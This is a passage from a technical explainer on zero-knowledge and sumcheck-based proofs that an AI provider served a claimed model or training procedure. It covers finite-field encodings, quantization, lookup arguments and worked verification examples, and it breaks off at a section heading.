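# Cryptographic proofs about model training and inference

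## What can be proved about a model, and the cryptography it needs

A cryptographic proof about an AI model is a piece of data that lets an outsider check a claim about the model, such as which model wrote an answer or what procedure trained it, without repeating the computation. In many designs, the outsider also never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. Theoretical computer scientists introduced proofs of this general kind in the 1980s. Their use in machine learning is more recent, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers a literature that starts in June 2017. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs for single replies of a 400-billion-parameter model, as reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,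 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### The claims that people want checked

Most users reach a large language model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. They cannot reliably tell from the text what produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could deliver less than it advertises, most of which would save it money. The provider could run a smaller or older model when demand is high, store the weights at lower numerical precision, skip layers, or drop the earlier part of a long conversation. It could also change the hidden instructions that precede the user's prompt, cut the hidden reasoning the model does before answering, or return a stored answer to a similar question.

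There is some evidence of model substitution, mostly about unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The study used the official APIs as its baseline, so it gives no evidence about them, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their findings to the other 14 resellers.

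The claims that people would like to check fall into four groups:

- This model gave this answer. Besides a provider who wants to save on computing, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names routing services that substitute a cheaper model, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. Outside evaluators have a related problem, since they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.
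- This procedure produced these weights. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could skip part of the customer's data or use different settings, and a developer could leave out a privacy step that it had promised, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.
- This data was, or was not, part of the training set. A developer that trained on copyrighted or personal records, or on the questions of a public test, has an obvious reason to deny it.
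- This model has this accuracy. A seller gains from an inflated score, and can get one by quietly choosing an easier test set or a different model.

### Inference and training as computations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the computation that produces an answer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that appears often in this literature, has 64 layers and uses lists of 5,120 numbers. Most of the computation in a layer consists of matrix products, which multiply these lists by fixed tables of weights. Between these products, the model applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The last product gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The server then picks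 one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A training step begins with a forward pass on examples whose correct continuation is known. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. A backward pass then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the trainer adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are θ′ = θ − ηg, where θ is the current weights, g is the gradient and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time starting from the weights the previous step produced.

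Both computations are therefore long chains of additions and multiplications with some non-linear functions in between. Peng and colleagues write the claim about an answer as the equation f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, which means that the model f with weights θ gives the answer ŷ for the prompt x. The prompt and answer are public. The witness, which the provider usually wants to keep secret, includes the weights and every intermediate value of the computation.

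### Provers, verifiers and three properties

The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. For a hosted model, the prover is normally the provider, and the verifier may be a client, an auditor or a regulator. The verifier assumes that the prover may cheat in any way.

Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's proof of a true statement. This is hard to achieve for language models because a server's rounding can differ slightly from the arithmetic that the proof describes, which may leave an honest prover unable to produce a proof. Song sets a target of at most one such failure in 2^20 (about a million) replies.

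Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, for instance 2^-100. The guarantee covers only the exact statement being proved. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open-weight language models, includes in that statement the rule for when a reply ends. Without the rule, a server could cut a reply short and still prove it, because every beginning of a valid reply would also be valid.

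Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates it with a password. Alice picks a random password x and publishes z = h(x), where h is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. She then wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published z. Sending him x would prove it but would also let him impersonate her. A zero-knowledge proof that she knows an x with h(x) = z convinces him without revealing anything else about x. The formal definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that receives only the public statement and still produces transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones, so Bob could have computed by himself whatever he learns from the proof.

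Sable lacks this property because each proof exposes a small random sample of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. This does no harm if the model's weights are already public.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Most of these proofs replace ordinary numbers with elements of a finite field. The fields described here consist of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. If p = 17, then 9 + 12 = 21 becomes 4, and 5 × 7 = 35 becomes 1. Dividing by 5 is therefore the same as multiplying by 7. Because p is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse like this, so one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) without rounding. To represent a small negative number, one adds p, so −3 becomes 14.

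A finite field also makes it possible to check a large computation with one random number. The simplest case is a test for matrix products known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose that the prover claims, modulo 17, that

- A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and AB = C = (2 5; 9 15),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The true product has 16 in the last place. The verifier draws a random r, say 3, forms the column (1, r) = (1, 3), and multiplies it by B and then by A. This gives first (6, 14) and then (0, 6). Multiplying the same column by the claimed C gives (0, 3). The results differ, so the verifier rejects, without ever having multiplied the two matrices.

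The test can miss an error only if the choice of r is unlucky. In any row where C is wrong, the difference between the two results is a nonzero polynomial in r of degree at most one, which is zero for at most one of the 17 values of r. For matrices with n rows and columns, the verifier uses the column (1, r, r², …, r^(n−1)), and a false product passes for at most n − 1 values of r. With n = 5,120, the test takes about 79 million multiplications, against 134 billion for the schoolbook product. The probability of missing an error is at most n − 1 divided by the size of the field. Sable works modulo 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, which is about 2.1 billion, so drawing r from that field would give an error probability of up to a few in a million. Sable therefore draws its challenges from a larger field of about 2^124 elements, built on the same prime, where the error probability of this test would be below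 2^-111.

### From interactive to non-interactive proofs

The test above works only because the verifier chooses r after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew beforehand that r would be 0 could write anything in the second column of C. Such a proof is interactive, meaning that the two parties must exchange messages. The record of their exchange proves nothing to an outsider, who cannot rule out that they agreed on r in advance.

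The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the exchange. The prover computes r by hashing everything sent so far, here A, B and C, and the verifier later recomputes the same hash. Any change to C changes r unpredictably, so the prover cannot choose C to suit r. The proof becomes a single message that anyone can check at any time. But a cheating prover can now retry in private, altering the false C and hashing until it gets an r that passes the check. Modulo 17, that would take about 17 attempts. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability ε, a prover who computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Qε. Solberg reports an ε of 2^-103 for Sable, so even a prover who computed 2^64 hashes would succeed with probability at most about 2^-39. This reasoning treats the hash as a perfectly random function, an idealisation that attackers have exploited in some protocols.

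### Commitments and Merkle trees

A proof that some weights turn the prompt into the answer is of little use, because the prover could make up weights that produce that answer. The prover must first fix its weights by publishing a commitment once, a short string that every later proof refers to.

The simplest commitment is a hash of the data. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. But to check a single weight against such a hash, the verifier would need all of the weights. A Merkle tree solves this. Suppose the weights come in four blocks, w1 to w4. The prover hashes each block to get the four leaves, h1 = H(w1) up to h4 = H(w4). It then hashes them in pairs, h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), and hashes the two results to get the root, H(h12, h34). The root is the commitment. To open the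 third block, the parties do the following:

1. The prover sends w3 together with two hashes, h4 and h12.
2. The verifier computes h3 = H(w3), then h34 = H(h3, h4), then H(h12, h34).
3. The verifier accepts w3 if the last value equals the published root.

To pass off a different block as w3, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path. Doubling the number of blocks adds one hash to the opening, so a tree with a billion leaves needs 30 hashes. The plain tree does not reliably hide its contents, because anyone who can guess a block can hash the guess and compare. A hiding commitment prevents this by adding a secret random string to each leaf before hashing. Proof systems for neural networks mostly use a related construction, the polynomial commitment, which the prover can open at any point of a polynomial that encodes the data.

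Using hashes makes the guarantee depend on the prover having limited computing power. There are far more possible models than 256-bit strings, so two models with the same commitment must exist, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them. Thaler distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover, from arguments, in which convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but take an exorbitant amount of computation to find. Nearly all the systems for machine learning are arguments, though most people call them proofs. The usual target is a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must hold a witness. Bob needs this in the password example because the existence of some x with h(x) = z doesn't show that Alice knows it.

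### Three kinds of evidence

Cryptographic proof competes with two older ways of checking a computation. One is to run it again. The other is to look for statistical traces of the model in its output. (Trusted hardware, which signs a statement about the code it runs, moves the trust to the chip's maker.)

| Evidence | What the verifier must hold | Whom or what it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof | The cryptographic assumptions, the source of the commitment and the checking program |
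| Re-execution | The weights, the full context with any hidden prompt, the random seed and suitable hardware | Its own computation, or at least one honest party if it delegates the work |
| Statistical fingerprint | A sample of answers, and the claimed model's weights or trusted access to that model | The calibration of the test, and that the provider treats test prompts like any others |

A client who checks FlashProve's proofs downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens, according to Pogorelec, and the check takes some 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The prover needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. The client also has to rely on the source of the commitment, which Solberg insists must never be the server. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files. For a closed model, the proofs show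 only that all answers came from the same committed weights, and somebody has to connect those weights to a name or a test result. An evaluator could do this by demanding proofs against the same commitment during the tests.

Re-execution takes less computation than a cryptographic proof and is easy to understand, but a client of a closed model cannot do it because they have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt. Even if the server publishes a compact record of its intermediate values, the checker needs the weights to compare them. A client can instead give the task to several parties and let a referee settle disagreements. Xia and colleagues point out that this requires only one of the parties to be honest. Exact comparison can also fail between honest runs, because floating-point rounding varies with the software, the number of requests the server processes together and the order of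 additions, and these differences can change the output text.

Fingerprints need the least cooperation from the provider. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes an audit that works from returned text alone, for models whose weights the auditor has. The auditor computes how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for the provider's sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and counts the answers that remain far too improbable. With 200 requests, one in ten of them answered by a substitute model, the audit detected the substitution with probability 0.69 or more in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time at each of 26 honest endpoints. These results are better than would be expected from Song's view that such cheating is undetectable at low rates. However, in one setting where the substitute was the previous release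 of the same model, the audit never detected the substitution when one in ten answers came from the substitute, and detected it only 7% of the time when one in four did.

A fingerprint can also mislead when the provider recognises the test prompts, because it can serve those honestly and still cheat on others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes benchmark evasion among the attacks it considers. Some of the deviations on Song's list are outside the audit by design. *API-TAIL* counts default system prompts and several levels of numerical precision as legitimate variation, because honest providers differ in them too.

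## Encoding neural-network arithmetic in a finite field

Language models normally run in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers release many models, stores a sign, an exponent and about eight significant binary digits, and the hardware rounds off whatever does not fit. A finite field has no rounding and no useful sense in which one element is larger than another. Its division is also not the kind a network needs. Modulo 101, dividing 43 by 8 gives 18 instead of 5.375, because 8 × 18 = 144 = 43 + 101. To prove a statement about a network, people must first rewrite the network as an integer model, in which every step is exact integer arithmetic, and then express that arithmetic modulo p.

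The integer model gives somewhat different answers from the original. Solberg points out that the server has to run the integer model for its users, because the proof covers only that model.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces each real number by an integer times a scale. Suppose that a layer multiplies the weights (0.30, −0.70) by the activations (1.70, 0.45), the numbers that reach it from the previous layer, and adds the two products. The exact result is 0.195. With a scale of 1/64 for the weights and 1/32 for the activations, the weights become the integers (19, −45) and the activations become (54, 14). The calculation then has three steps:

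1. Multiply and add the integers: 19 × 54 − 45 × 14 = 396. This step involves no rounding. Each unit is worth 1/64 × 1/32 = 1/2,048, so 396 stands for about 0.1934.
2. Rescale. If the next layer expects units of 1/32, divide by 64, which gives 6.19.
3. Round to 6, which stands for 0.1875.

The sum in the first step is exact because all the weights in it share one scale and all the activations share another. If each term had its own scale, the terms would need rounding before they could be added. Sable therefore gives each column of a weight matrix one scale and each row of activations another, so the combined scale is applied once, after the sum. All its scales are powers of two. The weights and the inputs to most matrix products are integers from −127 to 127, while the running list of numbers that each layer updates uses 24-bit numbers.

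For each row of activations, Sable uses the finest scale at which the largest entry still fits. One very large entry would leave the rest of the row with only a few distinct values, so Solberg first applies a random rotation to the model's internal coordinates, which spreads large entries across the row. In exact arithmetic, the rotation would not change the model's output.

### Rounding and range checks

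Additions and multiplications cannot directly express "divide by 8 and round down". The prover instead supplies the quotient q and the remainder r as part of the witness, and the proof shows that they satisfy two conditions. For the number 43, these are

43 = 8q + r and 0 ≤ r ≤ 7.

Over the integers, the only solution is q = 5 and r = 3. The second condition is a range check. Without it, the prover could claim q = 0 and r = 43, or choose any other q and adjust r to match.

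A field has no "less than" operation, so a range check needs its own construction. The prover can supply the three binary digits of r. The proof then shows that r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and that b(b − 1) = 0 for each digit b, which holds only if b is 0 or 1. This adds one value to the witness per digit. Sable instead looks r up in a table of permitted values, and a single lookup covers any range of up to 24 bits.

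Rounding to the nearest integer works the same way after adding half the divisor. To divide a sum a by 2^k, Sable's prover supplies only the result c, and a lookup shows that a + 2^(k−1) − 2^k·c lies between 0 and 2^k − 1. The prover doesn't need to store the remainder, since it can be computed from a and c.

### Wrap-around

The two conditions on q and r are still not enough, because the proof establishes the equation only modulo p. With p = 101, the false pair q = 18 and r = 0 passes, since 8 × 18 + 0 = 144, which equals 43 modulo 101. Each of the eight permitted remainders has a matching q, but only one of these eight pairs is correct. This problem, in which a relation holds modulo p but not over the integers, is called wrap-around, and it lets a prover change the computation and still produce a valid proof.

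Limiting q as well fixes this. If q lies between 0 and 11, then 8q + r is at most 95. Two integers between 0 and 100 that agree modulo 101 must be equal, so only the correct pair is left.

Every relation in a proof about a language model needs a limit on its size, and a small field leaves little room. Sable's prime, p, is just under 2^31. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, and the denominator of a softmax over a million tokens can reach 2^30. Solberg's design rule is that the largest possible sizes of all the terms in a constraint must add up to less than p. In the rounding step, the sum being rounded contributes up to 2^29.6, the rescaled result up to 2^30, and the remaining terms about 25 million. The total is about 1.91 billion, while p is 2.13 billion. Solberg proves that nearly all of Sable's constraints stay below 2^30.9. The exception is a step whose limit depends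 on the model's constants, and Sable restricts the shifts so that this step also stays below p.

If a sum would become too large, the integer model has to change. Attention, the part of a layer that combines information from earlier tokens, adds one weighted term for each token in the context. Sable adds these terms in blocks of 4,096 and rounds each block's sum before adding the sums together, which keeps every partial sum below 2^29.

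A missing limit can be hard to spot. Sable's normalization step uses the leading digits of a sum of squares, and it first multiplies small sums by a power of two. In Solberg's example, the sum is 130,050, and multiplying it by 2^14 gives p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p. A prover could therefore claim that the sum was about 2, which would make the normalization factor about 255 times too large. Sable prevents this by checking that the sum is below 2^16 whenever the prover scales it up. Solberg also built a forgery that used a similar gap in another step to change every token a small test model generated. The finished system rejects that forgery.

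The limits can also stop an honest prover. If a value leaves its permitted range, Sable's integer model may have no defined output, and the prover must abort. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 sequences designed to cause them, such as random bytes or one token repeated 4,096 times. None of these inputs reached a limit, although someone who knows the weights could search for one that does.

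### The size of the field

Proof systems for language models have used primes of three sizes. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, and FlashProve uses the 64-bit Goldilocks field. Two older systems, zkLLM (2024) and zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), use primes of about 255 bits, which come from elliptic-curve cryptography.

| Size of p | System | p divided by 2^29 | Source of random challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
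| 31 bits | Sable | About 4 | A larger field built on the same prime |
| 64 bits | FlashProve | About 2^35 | A larger field built on the same prime |
| About 255 bits | zkLLM, zkGPT | About 2^225 | The field itself |

A small field makes the prover faster, because a 31-bit element fits in one machine word, while a 255-bit element takes several words and each multiplication takes many instructions. A large field makes the design simpler, because one element can hold any intermediate value of a transformer. Quotients must still be limited to a range, because modulo any large prime, some element times 8 equals 43, even though 8 doesn't divide 43. But in a large field the limit can be very loose, and the designer doesn't have to account for every bit.

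### Lookup tables for non-linear functions

Softmax contains an exponential, and normalization contains a square root and a division. Networks also apply activation functions such as GELU or SiLU to each number separately. None of these functions can be written as a short sequence of additions and multiplications, and a polynomial that matched one exactly at 2^23 inputs would generally have a degree in the millions.

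An integer model can use a table instead, since each function has only finitely many possible inputs. The table lists every permitted input x with its rounded output y. The prover supplies y, and a lookup argument shows that the pair (x, y) is in the table. Sable needs a table of 32,769 rows for SiLU. GELU has a similar shape and would work the same way.

Softmax takes several steps. In Sable, the proof for one row of attention scores goes as follows:

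1. The prover names the largest score, M, and shows that it is one of the scores in the row.
2. For each score s, the prover looks up M − s in a table of 2^23 rows. The output is a suitably scaled exponential of −(M − s), multiplied by 1,024 and rounded. If some score were larger than M, then M − s would be negative. Modulo p, that is a number close to p, which is not in the table. The lookups therefore also show that M is the maximum.
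3. The outputs are the unnormalized attention weights, and their sum is the denominator D.
4. To divide by D, the prover takes its 16 leading binary digits, looks up their reciprocal in another table, multiplies and rounds. It does this to the finished weighted sum, which saves a division for every score.

Normalization can also use a table, and Sable uses one of reciprocal square roots. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a different method for ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. The prover supplies the root mean square, and the proof checks it with inequalities. For the list (3, 5, 6, 7), the squares add up to 119. The prover shows that 119 = 29 × 4 + 3, so the mean of the squares, rounded down, is 29. The method adds 1 for numerical stability, and the prover then shows that 5² ≤ 30 < 6², so the root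 is 5. Each inequality is a range check. The exact root mean square is 5.45, so in practice the integers must be much larger to keep the relative rounding error small.

### The LogUp identity

There are several lookup arguments. Sable uses LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022. Let a₁, …, a_N be the values that the prover looks up, let v run over the rows of the table, and let m(v) be the number of times that v occurs among the lookups. Then

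1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v).

If the table holds the numbers 0 to 7 and the prover looks up 3, 3 and 5, both sides equal 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5). If the prover tries to look up 43, the left side contains the term 1/(Z − 43), which no choice of the counts m can produce on the right. The prover commits to the lookups and the counts, the verifier then draws a random Z, and the prover proves that the two sides agree at that Z. To look up a pair (x, y), the prover combines it into the single number x + βy, where β is another random challenge.

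The prover's work grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table, so it is more efficient to share one table among many lookups. Sable puts all its fixed tables and range checks into a single table of 2^26 rows and tags each row with its purpose.

LogUp can fail if the number of lookups reaches p, the characteristic of the field. The sum of p copies of 1/(Z − 43) is p/(Z − 43), which is zero because p is zero in the field. With p = 101, a prover could look up 43, a value outside the table, 101 times without changing the sum. The identity forces the count of any value outside the table to be a multiple of p, so if there are fewer than p lookups, that count must be zero.

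Language models exceed this limit in a 31-bit field. Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B contains about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into more than 600 chunks of at most 2^30 each and gives each chunk its own list of counts, so no value can occur p times within a chunk. To avoid a separate proof over the table for each chunk, the verifier draws a random multiplier for each one, and the prover multiplies each chunk's identity by its multiplier and proves the sum. The prover fixes each chunk's total before the verifier draws the multipliers, so errors in different chunks have only a negligible chance of cancelling. With a 64-bit prime, the limit is above 10^19 lookups, so the problem does not arise in practice.

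### Circuit compilers

Sable's rules for rounding and tables are specific to a few families of models. A more general approach is to compile the network into constraints for an existing proof system. The best-known compilers, EZKL and ZKML, target Halo2, a system from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash.

Halo2 arranges the witness as a large grid. Each row holds a few values, and a gate is a fixed polynomial equation that the values in a row must satisfy, such as a × b + c = d. Other constraints force certain cells to be equal, so that the output of one row can be the input of another. Lookups handle the non-linear functions. This layout is called Plonkish, after an earlier proof system, PLONK. The compiler translates each operation of the network into rows of the grid, so a new architecture needs no new cryptography as long as the compiler supports its operations. According to *Verifiable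 evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024), which builds on EZKL, earlier work either relied on older and slower proof systems or used optimisations for particular architectures, such as convolutional networks.

This approach is inefficient for large matrix products. Multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix takes a·n·b multiplications, and a straightforward circuit needs a constraint for each. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, one product in a layer of Qwen2.5-32B has a = 4,096, n = 5,120 and b = 27,648, so it needs about 580 billion constraints. Each of the model's 64 layers has several such products.

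A circuit can avoid most of this by checking the product instead of recomputing it, on the same principle as Freivalds' algorithm. Wang uses an identity with a random number z. For a product Y = XW, it states that

Σᵢⱼ z^(ib+j)·Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib)·Xᵢₖ)(Σⱼ z^j·Wₖⱼ).

The left side packs all the entries of Y into one number. The right side uses each entry of X and W only once, plus n multiplications. The number of constraints is then proportional to an + nb, or about 163 million in the example, a reduction by a factor of more than 3,000. That is still too many for one circuit, so ZK-DeepSeek cuts the matrices into short segments, proves each one, and merges the proofs in a tree. Later multiplications can reuse the part of the proof that concerns only the weights.

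Developers of these systems concluded early that general-purpose provers were a poor fit. In *The Cost of Intelligence* (2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues compared the proving time and memory use of six proof systems, including Halo2, on simple fully connected networks, and used the results to argue for a custom prover. In 2025, Qu and colleagues proved an inference of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than ZKML. The speedup came partly from better handling of matrix products, and partly from redesigned proofs for non-linear layers and a more parallel prover.

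### The accuracy of integer models

An integer model has less precision than the original at almost every step. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of precision among the main difficulties of proving language-model inference. Solberg measured it for three models by comparing Sable's integer version with the BF16 original. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The greedy token is the one with the highest score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems.

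| Model | Increase in perplexity | Same greedy token as the original | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

Providers already accept a smaller loss of precision to save money. Two common 8-bit formats raised Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity by 0.7% and 1.6%, and the quantized models' greedy tokens matched the original's at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions.

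On Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model chose a different token from the original at 13.7% of positions, but it predicted the actual next token almost as often, 60.4% of the time against 62.0%. Many of the differences must therefore be between guesses of similar quality. In generated text, however, one different token can change everything that follows, and the integer model can behave differently in ways that a score does not show. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, against 92 for the original. Most of its lost points came from this change. Anyone who relies on tests of the original model would need to repeat them on the integer version.

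Solberg reports that the greedy token of FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. These rates are lower than any of Sable's, but they are for a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and FlashProve has no results on task benchmarks such as MMLU.

To find the cause of Sable's losses, Solberg made one step at a time more precise. Replacing the softmax tables with floating-point arithmetic did not help on any of the three models. On Qwen2.5-32B, the only change that made much difference was using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, the numbers from which attention computes its scores, which removed 37% of the gap in perplexity. Some of the loss also comes from tuning. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap without adding computation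 to the proof. The table above already includes this gain.

The 12-bit version is not provable as it stands, because its scores can reach 2^30, far beyond the 2^23 rows of the exponential table. Each score would need another rounding step before the lookup. Solberg estimates that the extra step would increase the proving time for Qwen2.5-32B by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

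## Sumcheck and layer-by-layer proofs of neural networks

Xia and colleagues note that most provers for large models use sumcheck instead of compiling the network into a general-purpose circuit. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. Over n short rounds, it reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to a claim about one value of a polynomial.

### Multilinear extensions

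Sumcheck works on polynomials, so the parties first turn every table of numbers into a polynomial. Suppose that a table f has 2^n entries, numbered in binary, so that each entry has an address of n bits. The multilinear extension of f, written f̃, is the only polynomial in n variables that has degree at most one in each variable and gives the right entry at every address. Its formula is

f̃(r) = Σ eq(r, x)·f(x),

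where x runs over all the addresses and eq(r, x) is the product of the factors rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ) over the n positions j. When r is itself an address, eq(r, x) is 1 for x = r and 0 for every other x, so the formula returns a single entry.

The variables can also take any other value in the field. Take the matrices A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8) and their product C = (19 22; 43 50). One bit u selects the row of C and one bit v selects the column, and the extension is

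C̃(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv.

At u = 1 and v = 0 this gives 43, the lower left entry. At u = 2 and v = 3 it gives 2·19 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·50 = 100, a weighted sum of all four entries.

If two tables differ in even one entry, their extensions differ at almost every point. By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, the extensions agree at a random point with probability at most n/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The verifier can therefore compare two tables by comparing their extensions at one random point.

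### The protocol, round by round

The prover claims that a polynomial g in n variables, with degree at most d in each, adds up to H over all 2^n combinations of bits. The parties then do the following:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(X). It should equal the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all values of the bits x₂ to xₙ. The verifier checks that its degree is at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H.
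2. The verifier draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) equals g₁(r₁). This sum has half as many terms.
3. The parties repeat both steps for x₂, x₃ and so on. In round j, the verifier checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) equals gⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁).
4. After n rounds, only the claim g(r₁, …, rₙ) = gₙ(rₙ) is left. The verifier checks it by evaluating g at that one point.

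If H is false, the true g₁ fails the check in the first step, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Unless r₁ is one of those points, the prover starts the next round with another false claim. The prover can succeed only if, in at least one of the n rounds, the challenge is a point where the true and false polynomials agree, so the soundness error is at most nd/|F|. The Fiat-Shamir transform makes the protocol non-interactive.

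### A matrix product modulo 101

The extension of a matrix product is a sum of the kind that sumcheck handles, as Thaler showed in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013):

C̃(u, v) = Σ Ã(u, x)·B̃(x, v),

where x runs over the addresses of the columns of A. Both sides have degree one in every variable and agree on all bits, so they are the same polynomial. With the matrices above and arithmetic modulo 101, a check at the random point (2, 3) goes like this:

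1. The verifier evaluates the extension of the claimed C at (2, 3) and gets 100.
2. Setting u = 2 mixes the rows of A with weights −1 and 2, which gives (5, 6). Setting v = 3 mixes the columns of B with weights −2 and 3, which gives (8, 10). The claim becomes 5·8 + 6·10 = 100. It has two terms, so one round is enough.
3. The prover sends g(x) = (5 + x)(8 + 2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
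4. The verifier draws the challenge 4. The polynomial gives 9·16 = 144, which is 43 modulo 101. From A and B, the verifier computes Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16. Their product is also 43, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 51 instead of 50 for the last entry of C. The extension at (2, 3) becomes 106, or 5 modulo 101. The true g fails in step 3, because its values at 0 and 1 still add up to 100. The prover can instead send g(x) + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 43 and 63. These add up to 106, so this polynomial passes step 3. But its value at the challenge 4 is 46, while the value computed from A and B is still 43, so the verifier rejects in step 4.

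A cleverer prover would choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at two values of x, and would have a 2 in 101 chance that the challenge is one of them. The error also goes undetected if the verifier's first point has u or v equal to 0, which has a similar chance.

Real systems use much larger fields. In the large product mentioned earlier, from a layer of Qwen2.5-32B with a 4,096-token prompt, each entry is a sum of 5,120 terms. The parties can pad this sum with zeros to 2^13 terms. Sumcheck then takes 13 rounds, in which the prover sends a total of 39 field elements. In a field of 2^124 elements, the total soundness error is below 2^-118.

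### Why the check is cheaper than the product

Like the random identity in ZK-DeepSeek's circuits, the check combines the equations for all n² entries of the n × n matrix C into a single equation with only n products. The whole check takes about n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices. The combined equation doesn't determine the individual entries of C, so the check can confirm a matrix product but cannot compute one.

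The proof also adds little work for the prover, which can compute C with any algorithm and then needs only about n² more steps. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Thaler measured 2.17 seconds for an ordinary multiplication of 64-bit integers, 0.03 seconds of extra work for the prover and 0.67 seconds for the verifier. With 2,048 rows, the times were 18.23, 0.13 and 2.89 seconds. Verifying was therefore about 3 times faster than multiplying at the smaller size and 6 times faster at the larger. The same multiplication took about four times as long modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, and a comparison with ordinary integers leaves out this slowdown from finite-field arithmetic.

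Freivalds' test also checks matrix products, but it is simpler and requires no extra work from the prover. For a single product that the verifier will read anyway, there is little reason to use anything else.

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to have all of C. In a neural network, C is usually an intermediate result, so the prover would have to send the activations of every layer, which takes a lot of bandwidth and exposes the model's inner workings. With sumcheck, the verifier needs only one value of C̃. In Thaler's example, the prover squares an n × n matrix k times. Freivalds' test needs all k results, or kn² numbers, while sumcheck needs only the last result and a number of further messages proportional to k log n. A related protocol for verifying the diameter of a graph with a million nodes needs kilobytes of communication, whereas sending the matrices would take terabytes.

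### From the output back to the weights

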